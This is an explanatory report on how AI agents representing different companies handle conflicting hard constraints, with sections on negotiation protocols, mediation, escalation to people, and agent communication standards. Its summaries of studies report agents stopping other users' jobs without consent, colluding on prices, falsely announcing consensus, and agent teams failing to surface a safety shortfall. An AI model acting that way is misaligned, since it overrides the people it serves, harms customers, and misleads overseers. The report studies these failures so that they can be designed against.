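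With three or more agents, the protocol needs a new definition of a concession. Suppose the supplier, the hospital and a carrier are choosing a delivery time. If a new offer only has to be better for one of the others, the supplier's agent can keep alternating between a morning slot that suits the hospital and an evening slot that suits the carrier. Each switch counts as a concession to one of them, so the livelock returns. Endriss examines seven definitions and shows that only this one allows endless talks. Talks do end if, for example, a new offer must be better for at least one of the others and worse for none.

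### Version C: nothing to concede

In version C, suppose the supplier's agent opens at 120 days and the hospital's agent at 7. The supplier's agent can come down to 90 and the hospital's can go up to 30. After that, neither may move, and the talks end in the next round with the offers 60 days apart. If the companies had compared their rules first, they would have seen that no agreement was possible.

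This failure is better than endless resets because it is explicit and quick. However, the protocol treats failing to agree as equally bad for both sides, whereas the retention setting is still set to some number after the talks fail. If that number is 30, the supplier keeps losing records.

For the talks to fail when they should, the hard constraints must limit which offers an agent may make. An operator who turns a constraint into a score removes that limit. Suppose the supplier's agent earns 100 points for keeping records for 90 days and one point for every extra dollar of revenue. A hospital could then get the agent to break the records rule, which the supplier may be legally bound to follow, by offering $101 more for the order. Raising the 100 points to a million would raise the price of a breach, but the agent would still treat the rule as a preference.

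### Version B: escrow

Version B has no middle ground either, since shipping comes before payment or after it. But the companies can add steps. With a bank providing escrow, an order would go as follows.

1. The hospital deposits the price with the bank.
2. The bank confirms to the supplier that it has the money.
3. The supplier ships the goods.
4. The hospital inspects them.
5. If the goods pass, the bank pays the supplier. If they fail, the hospital returns them and the bank refunds the deposit.

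Escrow protects the supplier from customers who don't pay and the hospital from paying for faulty goods, but it does not obviously comply with both rules as written. If a deposit counts as payment, the hospital's agent has paid before inspecting. If it doesn't, the supplier's agent has shipped before payment. Escrow therefore satisfies both rules only if a deposit counts as payment under the supplier's rule but not under the hospital's.

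That is possible because each company decides what its own rule means. The supplier can declare that a confirmed deposit satisfies its rule, and the hospital can declare that a refundable deposit doesn't breach its own. Once both do, the order can go ahead without either agent breaking a hard constraint. The agents may propose the arrangement, but they may not make these declarations for their principals. A person at each company can decide once and write the decision into the agent's instructions to cover every later order.

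The companies also have to agree on how the money is released. If only the hospital can report that the goods passed inspection, it could delay the supplier's payment by not inspecting them. An automatic release after ten days would protect the supplier, but whenever the hospital was late, it would pay for uninspected goods, which the hospital's rule forbids. An independent inspector might satisfy both companies but would add another fee.

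### What an agent needs to know before it bargains

An agent can look for such arrangements safely only if its operator has told it what it may trade. The table gives possible instructions for the hospital's agent.

| What the agent needs | Example |
|---|---|
| Hard constraints | Keep delivery records for at most 30 days |
| Preferences and their value | Each day below 30 is worth one point |
| Interpretations already approved | A refundable deposit is not a payment |
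| Who may approve a new interpretation | The finance director, for payment rules |
| What it may reveal | The 30-day limit, but not the highest price |
| What happens if the talks fail | Buy from another supplier |

If the operator has not said whether an instruction is a constraint or a preference, the agent has to guess. This happened in Anthropic's experiment, where some agents gave up their users' choice of language after losing a performance contest. The agent should treat the instruction as a constraint and ask, because mistaking a preference for a constraint delays the work, but the opposite mistake gives away something the principal may need.

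The approved interpretations matter because many agreements depend more on a rule's purpose than on its wording. Nancy Griffeth and Hugo Velthuijsen built this idea into negotiating agents for telephone networks in the early 1990s. Telephone companies were adding features that could conflict during a call. For example, one customer might pay to see every caller's number while another paid to keep hers secret. If the second customer called the first, one feature had to fail.

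In Griffeth and Velthuijsen's design, software agents acted for the parties to a call, and each agent had a hierarchy of goals. Showing the caller's number was one way to achieve the broader goal of telling the recipient who was calling. If the caller's agent rejected that proposal, the recipient's agent could propose another way to achieve the same goal, such as showing the caller's name. The caller's agent could accept this because she wanted to hide only her number.

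The agents could choose among means, but people had written down the goals beforehand. A language-model agent can guess at a purpose that nobody has written down. This makes it better at suggesting arrangements like escrow, but its guess may be wrong.

### A mediator for a festival

A mediator is a third party, human or software, that proposes outcomes to the agents in conflict. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a mediator helps when language-model agents have incompatible norms. Three agents, each representing a community, had to plan a cultural festival together. The researchers described the communities in simplified terms chosen to produce conflict.

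| Community | Some of its agent's demands |
|---|---|
| East Asian | A large midday performance and a formal round-table banquet |
| South Asian religious | Absolute silence at midday, no shoes in sacred areas, strictly separate vegetarian food |
| Modern Western | Shoes on for safety, consent and privacy, a buffet |

The three agents spoke at the same time in each of ten rounds. A fourth agent then summarised their positions, listed the conflicts and scored the group's convergence from 0 to 10. A run counted as a success if the score ever reached 8. The researchers ran the experiment three times with this neutral summary and three times with the fourth agent acting as a mediator. The only difference was that the mediator's prompt also told it to propose compromises.

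Without mediation, the scores fluctuated. One run occasionally passed 8 from round 7 onwards, and the other two stayed near 5. With mediation, the scores rose sharply by the second or third round, and all three runs settled between 9 and 10.

The published logs show why concessions alone did not work. In one unmediated run, the South Asian agent asked for silence from 12:00 to 12:30. The East Asian agent offered ten minutes of silence after its performance, then fifteen, then twenty, but none of these concessions satisfied the demand for thirty minutes starting at noon. In a mediated run, the East Asian agent moved its performance to 1:00. That solution had been available all along, and it kept the full half-hour of silence by having the East Asian agent give up its preferred time.

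Mediation seems to have helped the agents find an outcome, although three runs per condition is very little evidence. It is less clear whether the outcomes satisfied everyone's constraints, because the mediator scored the convergence its own proposals were supposed to produce, and the system used no other measure of success. Under the scoring guide, a plan could also score 8 with minor disagreements still open.

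Some of the mediator's suggested compromises cut into demands that an agent had called absolute. One gave up part of the midday silence, and another replaced the rule about wearing shoes with safer flooring and controls around the area. The Western community might have accepted the flooring and controls as serving the same purpose, but nobody in the experiment had the authority to accept them on its behalf. The one mediated plan in the logs keeps the full silence, but a high score would not have guaranteed this, because a plan with half the silence could have scored 9 if the agents had stopped objecting.

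The mediator also pressured the agents. It reported how a neutral audience might see them, described the South Asian agent as "unyielding", showed that agent's reputation falling, and later warned of bad press if the talks stalled. Such pressure may be reasonable when an agent is being stubborn about a preference, but it rewards an agent for breaking its principal's rule when the disagreement is over a hard constraint. If the hospital and the supplier used a mediator, they could give it both lists of hard constraints and have ordinary software reject any proposal that broke one.

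### Secret limits

Agents may fail to agree even when both would gain, because each has a reason to hide how far it can go. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, under certain assumptions, no negotiating procedure can avoid this. Their theorem concerns a seller with one item and a buyer who may want it. The seller alone knows what the item costs her, and the buyer alone knows what it is worth to him. Under the theorem's assumptions, no procedure can have all four of these properties:

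- a sale takes place whenever the item is worth more to the buyer than it costs the seller;
- each side does best by reporting its figure honestly, if the other does too;
- neither side expects to lose by taking part;
- nobody outside the deal has to subsidise it.

The theorem assumes that the two figures are independent, that each side knows the range and likelihood of the other's possible figures, and that both care only about their average gain. The two ranges must also overlap, so that neither side can be sure in advance that a sale is worthwhile.

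Suppose the supplier's cost and the hospital's value for an order can each be anything from $0 to $100, with every amount equally likely. Each agent submits a sealed price, and if the hospital's price is at least as high as the supplier's, they trade halfway between the two. In the best-known pair of strategies, the supplier's agent asks for two-thirds of its cost plus $25, and the hospital's agent bids two-thirds of its value plus $8.33. If the cost is $50 and the value is $70, both sides would gain from trading at $60. But the supplier's agent asks for $58.33 and the hospital's agent bids $55, so they don't trade.

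With these strategies, the agents trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least $25. They miss about 44% of the worthwhile sales, but these are the least valuable and account for about 16% of the possible gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure does better on average in this example, if taking part is voluntary and nobody subsidises it.

The theorem does not cover every negotiation. If everyone knows that the cost is between $40 and $60 and the value between $80 and $100, a fixed price of $70 always works. The theorem also does not apply directly to version A, where the agents choose from a short list of periods and no money changes hands, although they have a similar incentive to exaggerate. Two agents that always told the truth would avoid the problem, but each company would have to trust that the other had not instructed its agent to overstate its limit.

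Huang and colleagues also tested bargaining with private limits. A supplier's agent and a purchaser's agent had ten rounds to name the same price. The supplier's cost and the purchaser's limit were 40 and 120 in one setting and 70 and 150 in the other, so a deal was always possible, with 80 to share. The researchers varied what the supplier's agent knew about the purchaser.

When the supplier's agent knew the purchaser's exact limit, its share of the 80 reached as much as 56% in the first setting and 68% in the second. But agreements fell almost to zero in one condition of the second setting, where the supplier's agent knew that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no other supplier, but didn't know the limit. It may have known enough to hold out for a high price without being able to judge how high it could go.

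Each condition had only three runs, so these results could be partly chance, and they do not form a clear pattern. A vague hint that the purchaser was in a hurry slightly lowered the supplier's share in the first setting and raised it in the second. But incompatible limits did not cause the breakdowns, so an operator that sees talks fail should not conclude that the rules conflict. A third party can check whether they do by comparing both sides' limits in confidence.

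### One agent for everyone

If separate agents bargain badly, the principals could share a single agent that knows everyone's requests. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared the two arrangements in four simulated settings where users' requests competed but left room for compromise. Either one agent, the coordinator, served all the users, or each user had an agent that could message the other agents. The table gives the average results for two models, as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

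| Setting | Opus 5: one agent | Opus 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: one agent | Sonnet 5: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Programmers share a queue for merging code | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Patients need urgent clinic appointments, with the facts given in one call | 83 | 71 | 89 | 85 |
| The same, with the facts spread over several calls | 85 | 70 | 60 | 45 |

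In the fourth setting, groups shared a food order or a booking, and one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents. It also did better on requests that concerned safety, such as eating early because of a medication schedule.

Poor timing may explain part of this gap. The requesting user's agent nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had read it in only 47% to 67% of cases, and unread requests were honoured much less often. In 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model, at least one agent changed the order in a way that violated the request, for instance by adding an item the user had declined. Paliskara and colleagues did not establish that such changes caused the gap. When they reran failed cases with Opus 5, 46% succeeded without any change,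 and 73% succeeded with software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Such a check takes little effort and doesn't require any principal to give anything up.

Better procedures can also close the gap between separate agents and a single one. In the clinic, stricter instructions about booking and following up raised Opus 5's separate agents from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. The single agent did not have those instructions, so this result does not show that separate agents are better.

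These scores measure the group's result, which can rise when an agent overrides someone's request. In the computing-budget setting, agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Agents running on Opus 5 never interfered. A hospital choosing between the two arrangements would need to know how often the agents kept their rules under each one and how much work they got done.

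A single agent that serves several users also has problems. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models in this role. When users' requests conflicted, the models were less accurate at carrying out the right ones. GPT-5.6-Sol fell from 94% to 87%, and the older Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86% to 62%. The models also got worse at keeping secrets as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 99.9 for privacy, but only 60.4 for helping users who were entitled to the information.

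The models also had to arrange meetings by asking each participant when they were free. The best, GLM-5.3, succeeded in 80% of cases. Models failed when they found no time, chose one that broke a participant's stated limits, or assumed availability that nobody had confirmed. Llama-3-70B, an old model, once announced a consensus even though a participant had said the time did not work. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 85% of cases when users stated all their availability at the start and 75% when they revealed only part of it, so a shared agent does not remove the problem of hidden limits.

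When Yang and colleagues tested conflicting requests, they gave each user a level of authority so that the model could tell whose instruction to follow. Employees of one company may have such a ranking, but the hospital and the supplier do not. If the supplier operated the shared agent, the hospital would have to trust a trading partner's software with its payment rule and the highest price it would pay, so a neutral operator would be easier to accept.

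Even then, the shared agent would help mainly with version A, where it could read both ranges and immediately propose a period. In version C it would find no period to propose. In version B it could suggest escrow, but it could not decide for either company whether a deposit satisfies that company's rule.

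## Escalation to people: who decides, and what agents do while they wait

Agents need to escalate a conflict to a person with the authority to decide it when negotiation has failed or the proposed deal depends on a new reading of a rule. Version A should not need escalation, since the agents may choose any period from 14 to 30 days themselves. In version B, a person at each company has to decide whether a deposit counts as payment. In version C, somebody has to change a rule or call off the arrangement.

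### When to escalate, and to whom

An agent should escalate when it has good reason to think that none of its permitted steps will help. The usual signs are these:

- A check finds no permitted outcome, or no permitted sequence of steps that completes the work.
- The same rule blocks the same step again although nobody else is using the resource.
- The measure of progress has not improved for an agreed number of rounds, or the agents have used up a shared limit on changes.
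- A proposed deal depends on an interpretation that the principal has not approved.
- An irreversible action will happen before the agents are likely to agree.

Where possible, the software that enforces the rules should escalate conflicts to a person, because language models are unreliable at this. In the WhoWins tests, fewer than 3% of the replies that picked one of two conflicting instructions mentioned the conflict.

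An agent should escalate the case to the person who can change the rule, who is often not the person who assigned the task. The ward manager who ordered the gloves cannot waive the hospital's inspection rule, but the finance director can. Each operator should list these people and a deputy for each before deployment, because an agent without a list will probably ask whoever it spoke to last.

Here is what the message might contain in version C.

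| Part of the message | Example |
|---|---|
| The conflicting rules | The supplier must keep delivery records for at least 90 days, and the hospital for at most 30 |
| The evidence | No number satisfies both rules, and the agents have reset the period six times since Monday |
| The options, and who must approve each | Raise the limit to 90 (hospital); lower the minimum to 30 (supplier); delete staff names on day 30 and the rest on day 90 (both); keep separate records (both) |
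| The cost of delay | The oldest record turns 30 days old in nine days, and after that one company's rule will be broken whatever the system does |
| The deadline | Seven days from now, which leaves two days to carry out the decision |
| What happens meanwhile | Nobody can change the setting, and no new orders enter the shared system |

Both companies should receive the same escalation message. If each agent writes its own, each may present its principal's rule as fixed and the other company's as negotiable. The message should also mention any law that a rule is based on.

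The operators also have to decide what happens if nobody answers. If the default breaks a hard constraint, agents would break the rule whenever someone missed an email. In version C, a safe default would be "no new orders" rather than "set the period to 60 days".

### Recording the decision

The record should state who decided, why and on what authority, which rule changed, which orders the change covers, and when it expires. Each operator then has to update its agent's rules. If the approval stays in an email, both agents still have the old rules and the resets will resume. CAAF records a person's authorisation and then changes the rule, but only for a single organisation.

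*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a draft standard for recording such decisions. When a person changes an agent's proposal, CHAP stores the exact difference, the reason, the policies concerned and the time. An optional flag shows whether the person only reworded the agent's decision or replaced it. Because nobody can edit earlier entries in the log, the log for version C should refer to delivery records without copying them. Otherwise, it would preserve what the hospital must delete. The paper lists the conflict between a permanent log and legal rights to erasure among its unsolved problems.

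The form of the record affects how well later agents follow it. In *RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), teams of coding agents turned recurring problems into rules, such as a required review before anyone changes a shared interface. New agents with no memory of the earlier work then received some of these rules. Their code behaved correctly in 25.4% of tests without the rules, 34.6% with the rules as text, and 41.2% when software also applied the rules to their work. These rules were working practices inside one team, so the gain may be different for a settlement between companies. The result is still a reason to put the settlement into the enforcement software as well as the agents' prompts.

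### Agents that do not raise the problem

Escalation depends on at least one agent noticing a problem and taking responsibility for it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often fail to do this when they work in a group.

In one test, Claude models built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 patients at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged everyone else at $500 each, the average would be $1,445.

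Either one agent did the whole job, or a project-manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but 5 points or less for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6. In the Mythos Preview transcripts, teams tested the complete program less often, found fewer of its failures, and were less likely to try to fix those they found. Across all the models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap.

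Telling the coding agents to escalate safety concerns to the project manager did not reliably close the gap, and neither did having them review one another's work or giving them a group chat. Naming one coding agent as safety lead, with the power to change any file, worked better. It raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points over an ordinary team, averaged across the models. The gain was about 32 points when the project manager also wrote a document of the safety requirements. This combination was also the most reliable remedy when the agents built a news recommender in a second test, although it closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6.

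Requiring agents to escalate is probably not enough, because an agent that never checks the overall result has nothing to report. At the hospital, separate agents might place orders, receive goods and make payments, and each could correctly regard its own step as finished or waiting even if the order never arrives. The hospital should make one of them responsible for whether the order arrives, and tell it which person to contact if it doesn't.

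The experiment tested only Claude models working for one principal. It measured how the teams traded safety against cost, so it does not show that a lead makes agents more likely to tell people that two goals conflict. A lead who can change any file also has no equivalent between companies. The hospital and the supplier could each name a lead and let both leads see the status of the whole order, but neither lead could change the other company's rules.

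### Who has authority over the conflict

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) considers who can act when agents belong to different organisations, and sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, prepared the work for the Australian government and published it in August 2026.

| Arrangement | Who can decide a conflict of rules | Example |
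|---|---|---|
| Singular governance: one organisation governs every agent | That organisation, which can change any of its rules and stop any agent | The hospital's purchasing agent and its records agent disagree |
| Federated governance: several organisations accept a common framework | Each organisation for its own rules, and an arbitrator if the framework names one | The hospital and the supplier trade under a contract or on a platform |
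| Open environment: the agents have no common framework | Nobody can decide for both sides | The hospital's agent meets an unknown seller online |

An "organisation" in this scheme can be a division or a team. Two departments of one hospital may therefore run into the same problem as two companies, but the departments have a common superior who can settle it.

For federated governance, Reid and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on how to resolve disputes. The agreement can name arbitrators, specify what evidence they will accept, and set a period in which either side may cancel a large commitment. Without such terms, each principal can insist that its own agent acted correctly, and in versions B and C both would be right. The arbitrator's authority comes from the agreement, so the arbitrator cannot override a law that requires deletion after 30 days.

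Authority can also change while a case is open. In one example, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during the negotiation. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The company can't reverse the purchase on its own and has to use the marketplace's dispute process. An agent that has waited several days for a decision should check that the approval is still valid before it acts.

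In an open environment, the hospital's agent has nobody to appeal to. It should treat the unknown seller as untrusted and decline any deal that its own rules do not permit.

These recommendations are largely untested for disputes between agents. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few had deliberately connected their agents, even internally. The closest case they cite to the hospital and its supplier is Walmart, which uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, but people still negotiate for the suppliers.

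### How two reviewers can deadlock

Suppose version C goes to the hospital's head of records and the supplier's compliance manager. Each can change only their own company's rule.

| | Supplier keeps its 90-day minimum | Supplier lowers its minimum to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital keeps its 30-day maximum | The conflict remains | The period is 30 days |
| Hospital raises its maximum to 90 | The period is 90 days | The agents can choose any period from 30 to 90 days |

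Either person can end the conflict by giving way, if the rule is company policy and not law, but neither can decide for the other company. One concession is enough, so each has a reason to wait for the other to make it.

Office procedures can turn this reluctance into a deadlock. For example, the hospital might grant exceptions only after the supplier confirms in writing that it cannot shorten its period, while the supplier might review its period only after a customer confirms in writing that it cannot accept a longer one. Each reviewer then waits for the other's letter, just as the agents in version B wait for payment and shipment.

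The reviewers can livelock too. If the shared system accepts an approval from either company, the head of records can approve 30 days and the compliance manager can then approve 90. The resets continue more slowly, with a reviewer approving each one.

The reviewers could receive a joint proposal for 60 days that takes effect only once both have signed it, so neither company has to commit first. They may still refuse, so the procedure needs a deadline and further steps, such as referring the dispute to a senior manager from each company, then to an arbitrator, and finally ending the arrangement.

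CHAP offers several voting rules for decisions by more than one person, and the choice among them also matters. If any one person's approval is enough, the supplier's reviewer could waive the hospital's rule. A weighted vote could have the same effect if the supplier had more votes. If everyone must approve, both companies keep their constraints but can deadlock, as they can under deny-overrides.

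### What A2A, MCP and CHAP provide

A2A (Agent2Agent) is an open standard for communication between agents from different developers. In version 1.0, every task has a state. Two states interrupt the task: "input required" and "authentication required". Four states end it: "completed", "failed", "cancelled" and "rejected". In Google Cloud's documentation, "input required" means the task needs information to complete, and "rejected" means the agent has decided not to perform it.

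In version B, the supplier's agent could mark the order "input required" and ask for payment. The hospital's agent could pass the request to a person, but A2A has no separate state for a conflict of rules, so the state would be the same if the supplier only needed a delivery address. The hospital also cannot inspect the supplier's agent to find the cause. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, A2A assumes the other agent is opaque, so a company sees that agent's description, a task number and the task's states, but none of the agent's tools or plans. This protects the supplier's private information, but the hospital must rely on whatever explanation the supplier's agent sends.

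The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data. Its rules for asking people questions, Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (July 2026 edition), let a server, a program that provides a tool, ask the user of the connected application for input. The user can accept, decline or cancel (close the question without choosing), so the server can distinguish a refusal from a missing answer.

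The supplier's server could use this to ask a hospital employee to choose between 30 and 90 days. But the question would go to whoever was using the application, perhaps the ward manager, who has no authority over records. The supplier's own compliance manager would not be consulted. The server can also send the user to a web page. "Accept" then means only that the user agreed to open the page, so it would be wrong to log it as an approval.

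CHAP comes closest to what version C needs. An agent can declare that it will not decide, and give a category such as "policy_conflict" or "authority_boundary". A coordinating program records this and opens an escalation to a suitable person or group. During a task, an agent can also ask a short question with fixed options, a deadline and a default answer. People with the right permissions can pause work, resume it or roll it back.

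CHAP version 0.2 (June 2026) is a draft, and its procedures apply within one shared workspace. When two organisations keep separate workspaces, a "bridge" passes work between them. Shahid and colleagues say this still leaves open how to verify identities, translate one organisation's policies for another, and resolve disputes. The hospital's agent and the supplier's agent could each open a case with their own organisation's staff, but CHAP does not yet define how to merge the two cases.

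None of the three protocols specifies who may decide a dispute between two organisations or what happens if their reviewers disagree. The organisations have to cover both in their contract. They can then use the protocols to carry the messages, and A2A allows extensions that could include a common form for disputes.

### What to hold, reverse and keep running

While people decide, the agents should stop anything that would make the decision harder to carry out and continue any work the conflict does not affect.

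| | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | The payment and the shipment | Changes to the retention setting, and new orders that would add records |
| Reverse | The supplier's reservation of stock, if another customer needs it | Any block that one agent has placed on the other's access |
| Keep running | Other orders, and checks on the hospital's stock of gloves | Deliveries that do not use the shared records |

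Version C leaves open what to do about deletions. If the shared system is new, the reviewers have some time, because no record is yet 30 days old and neither company has lost anything. After day 30, keeping the records does less lasting harm than deleting them, because the system can still delete them later.

The hospital could therefore agree before deployment that the system may lock records for up to ten extra days during a dispute, so that neither company's staff can read them. A person with authority over the 30-day rule has to approve this exception. If a law sets the limit, the companies should arrange separate records before the first one reaches day 30.

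An order to stop also has to reach every program doing the work. Reid and colleagues warn that agents started by another agent may keep running after that agent shuts down. They recommend passing the shutdown signal on to the started agents and giving each one a time limit. A2A does not guarantee that a request to cancel a task will succeed, so an agent should confirm that the work has stopped before telling the reviewers that it has.

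Waiting can cause harm even when it breaks no rule. Suppose the hospital has six days of gloves left when version B deadlocks, and another supplier can deliver in two days. The purchasing agent has to order from that supplier by the end of day four, whether or not the reviewers have answered. It needs advance permission to do so, or it will have to escalate that decision too.

Stopping can also be dangerous. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith asks what a driverless car does while it waits for remote help. A car can manage the wait if it keeps moving safely or finds a safe place to stop. If it pauses in a lane of moving traffic, where a human driver would not, it arguably deserves a lower automation rating.

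### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, explains that the company's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that this is safe. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, which delayed answers and added to congestion on already overloaded streets. Waymo paused the service and told the cars to pull over and park.

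The city's account shows the harm the waiting caused. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and emergency workers removed at least two of them. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

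City supervisors questioned Waymo at a hearing on 2 March 2026. The company apologised and said the surge in requests had also slowed answers on its hotline for emergency services. City officials said one response had taken almost an hour, and both sides agreed that Waymo relied too much on emergency workers to move its cars.

Waymo had already announced that it would give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. At the hearing, it said it had also adjusted the driving system, given its hotline staff more training and created a system for handling the most important problems first. It declined to say how many remote operators it had per car, how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic, or when it would have more capacity to respond.

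The backlog came from an overloaded escalation channel rather than a conflict between principals. The cars all belonged to Waymo and followed its rules, and by Waymo's account they were waiting for confirmations that its staff had the authority to give. More staff or fewer questions would have shortened the wait. In version C, extra reviewers at the hospital would not help, because they could not lower the supplier's minimum.

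Poor management of the queue may have made the delays worse. Smith wrote before Waymo published its account and considered several explanations, including a loss of wireless communication. He also noted that some stalled cars were blocking others. An operator who answered requests strictly in order of arrival might clear a car to proceed when it still could not move, because the car in front of it was further down the list.

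Agents that trade can produce a similar surge. If a new law changed how long hospitals may keep delivery records, the agents of hundreds of suppliers might escalate the same conflict on the same morning.

### Queues, alert fatigue and unread approvals

Suppose a trading platform has ten reviewers who each need six minutes per case, so they clear 100 cases an hour. If 150 arrive every hour, the queue grows by 50 an hour. After three hours, 150 cases are waiting, and a new one will wait an hour and a half. If arrivals then fall to 80 an hour, the queue shrinks by only 20 an hour and takes another seven and a half hours to clear.

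Reviewing urgent cases first shortens their wait but does not shorten the queue. If 15 of the 150 hourly cases are urgent and go straight to a reviewer, reviewers can handle only 85 of the others an hour. A routine case that arrives after three hours waits about an hour and three quarters.

Reducing the number of cases works better. If 60 of the 150 concern the same pair of rules and an earlier decision already covers them, only 90 cases an hour need a new decision, and the reviewers can keep up. Agents should also send each case only once, because reviewers will spend time sorting out copies if every waiting agent resends its case after an hour. A decision that needs both companies takes as long as the slower company takes to decide.

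Reviewers under pressure can also clear a queue by approving cases without reading them. Ten reviewers spending six seconds on each case could approve 6,000 an hour, and a manager who tracked only the queue's length would see a large improvement. Reid and colleagues describe how people come to trust automated proposals too much, and how repeated requests wear down their attention until approval becomes a reflex. Over time, reviewers may also lose the skills they need to judge the cases.

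This alert fatigue is especially harmful when the decision is about a hard constraint. The head of records may have the authority to relax the 30-day limit, but if she approves the fortieth request of the morning without reading it, the hospital has given up its rule and nobody has considered whether it should.

Reid and colleagues suggest capping each reviewer's workload and tracking how long reviewers spend on a case, how old the queue is and how often they overrule the agents. When the workload exceeds the cap, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Automated rules can handle low-risk actions that are easy to reverse, leaving reviewers more time for the rest.

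They also recommend inserting cases with known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. For version C, the platform could send the hospital's reviewer a 60-day proposal with a note that it complies with both companies' existing rules. The proposal breaks both, and the reviewer needs only the hospital's 30-day limit to see that the note is wrong. The real setting must not change if the reviewer approves the test proposal.

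## Judging whether a method keeps every principal's legitimate constraints

A reviewer who rejects the 60-day test proposal only by comparing it with the hospital's written limit has not asked whether that limit deserves protection. A method for handling stalls can fail by overriding a constraint that a principal was entitled to impose, or by protecting a rule that the principal had no authority to write or never meant to be fixed.

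### Which constraints are legitimate

| Question | A rule that passes | A rule that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Does the principal have authority over the matter? | The hospital forbids its agent to pay for uninspected goods | The hospital requires the supplier to delete the supplier's own accounts |
| Is the rule lawful? | The supplier keeps records for as long as tax law requires | The supplier forbids its agent to mention a safety recall |
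| Does the rule respect people outside the deal? | The hospital refuses gloves that fail inspection | In a shortage, the hospital requires its agent to buy every glove in the region |
| Is the rule really hard? | The finance director refuses exceptions at any discount | The purchasing office waives the rule whenever a supplier offers 5% off |

Authority is easy to judge when a rule concerns only its principal's own affairs. Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara (2003), in *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights*, contrast choosing the colour of one's shirt with smoking in a public space. One person's choice of shirt doesn't restrict anyone else's. But a smoker's right to smoke and a non-smoker's right to clean air can't both hold in the same room, so society has to decide which right to grant. The retention setting in version C resembles the smoking case. Each company has authority over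 its own records, but one setting governs both companies' records, so their rules can both be legitimate and still conflict.

The question about outsiders matters because agents can satisfy all their principals at someone else's expense. Anthropic ran a pricing game in which three to eight agents acted as sellers with the same wholesale price, and each had to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct channels, they still used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny. An evaluator who checked only the sellers' constraints might find nothing wrong, although customers would pay more.

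The best evidence that a rule is really hard is probably what the principal's staff did the last time somebody asked for an exception.

If several people apply these tests together, the order of their questions can change the result. Suppose a panel of three is judging the supplier's 90-day rule and agrees that a rule is legitimate only if it is lawful and within the supplier's authority.

| Panel member | Within its authority? | Lawful? | Legitimate? |
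|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel finds the rule legitimate if it votes on authority and lawfulness first, but not if it votes on legitimacy first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes procedures that take questions in a fixed order and let earlier answers bind later ones. These procedures give consistent answers, but whoever sets the order can manipulate the outcome. The companies should therefore agree on the order before they have a dispute.

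### Preferences presented as hard constraints

A method that reliably protects hard constraints gives every principal a reason to claim more of them. In version A, the supplier really needs only 14 days and the hospital can accept up to 30. Suppose each agent believes whatever limit the other states. The table shows the supplier's points, on the scale used in the worked negotiation.

| | Hospital states its real maximum, 30 | Hospital claims a maximum of 14 |
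|---|---|---|
| Supplier states its real minimum, 14 | 18 days, 14 points | 14 days, 10 points |
| Supplier claims a minimum of 30 | 30 days, 26 points | No agreement, 0 points |

If *p* is the chance that the hospital is honest, the supplier averages 14*p* + 10(1 − *p*) points by being honest and 26*p* points by making the false claim. The false claim has the higher average whenever *p* is above about 45%, so a supplier that expects most customers to be honest will do better by lying to them.

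An agent may struggle to notice such claims. Anthropic tested whether Claude models could spot an unreliable source without being warned about it. A model made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four simulated scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. As the lying rate increased, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a false report would eventually contradict an honest one. The hospital's agent has no second report on the supplier's real minimum, so its task is harder.

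Four checks can make overstatement less attractive, though each has a weakness.

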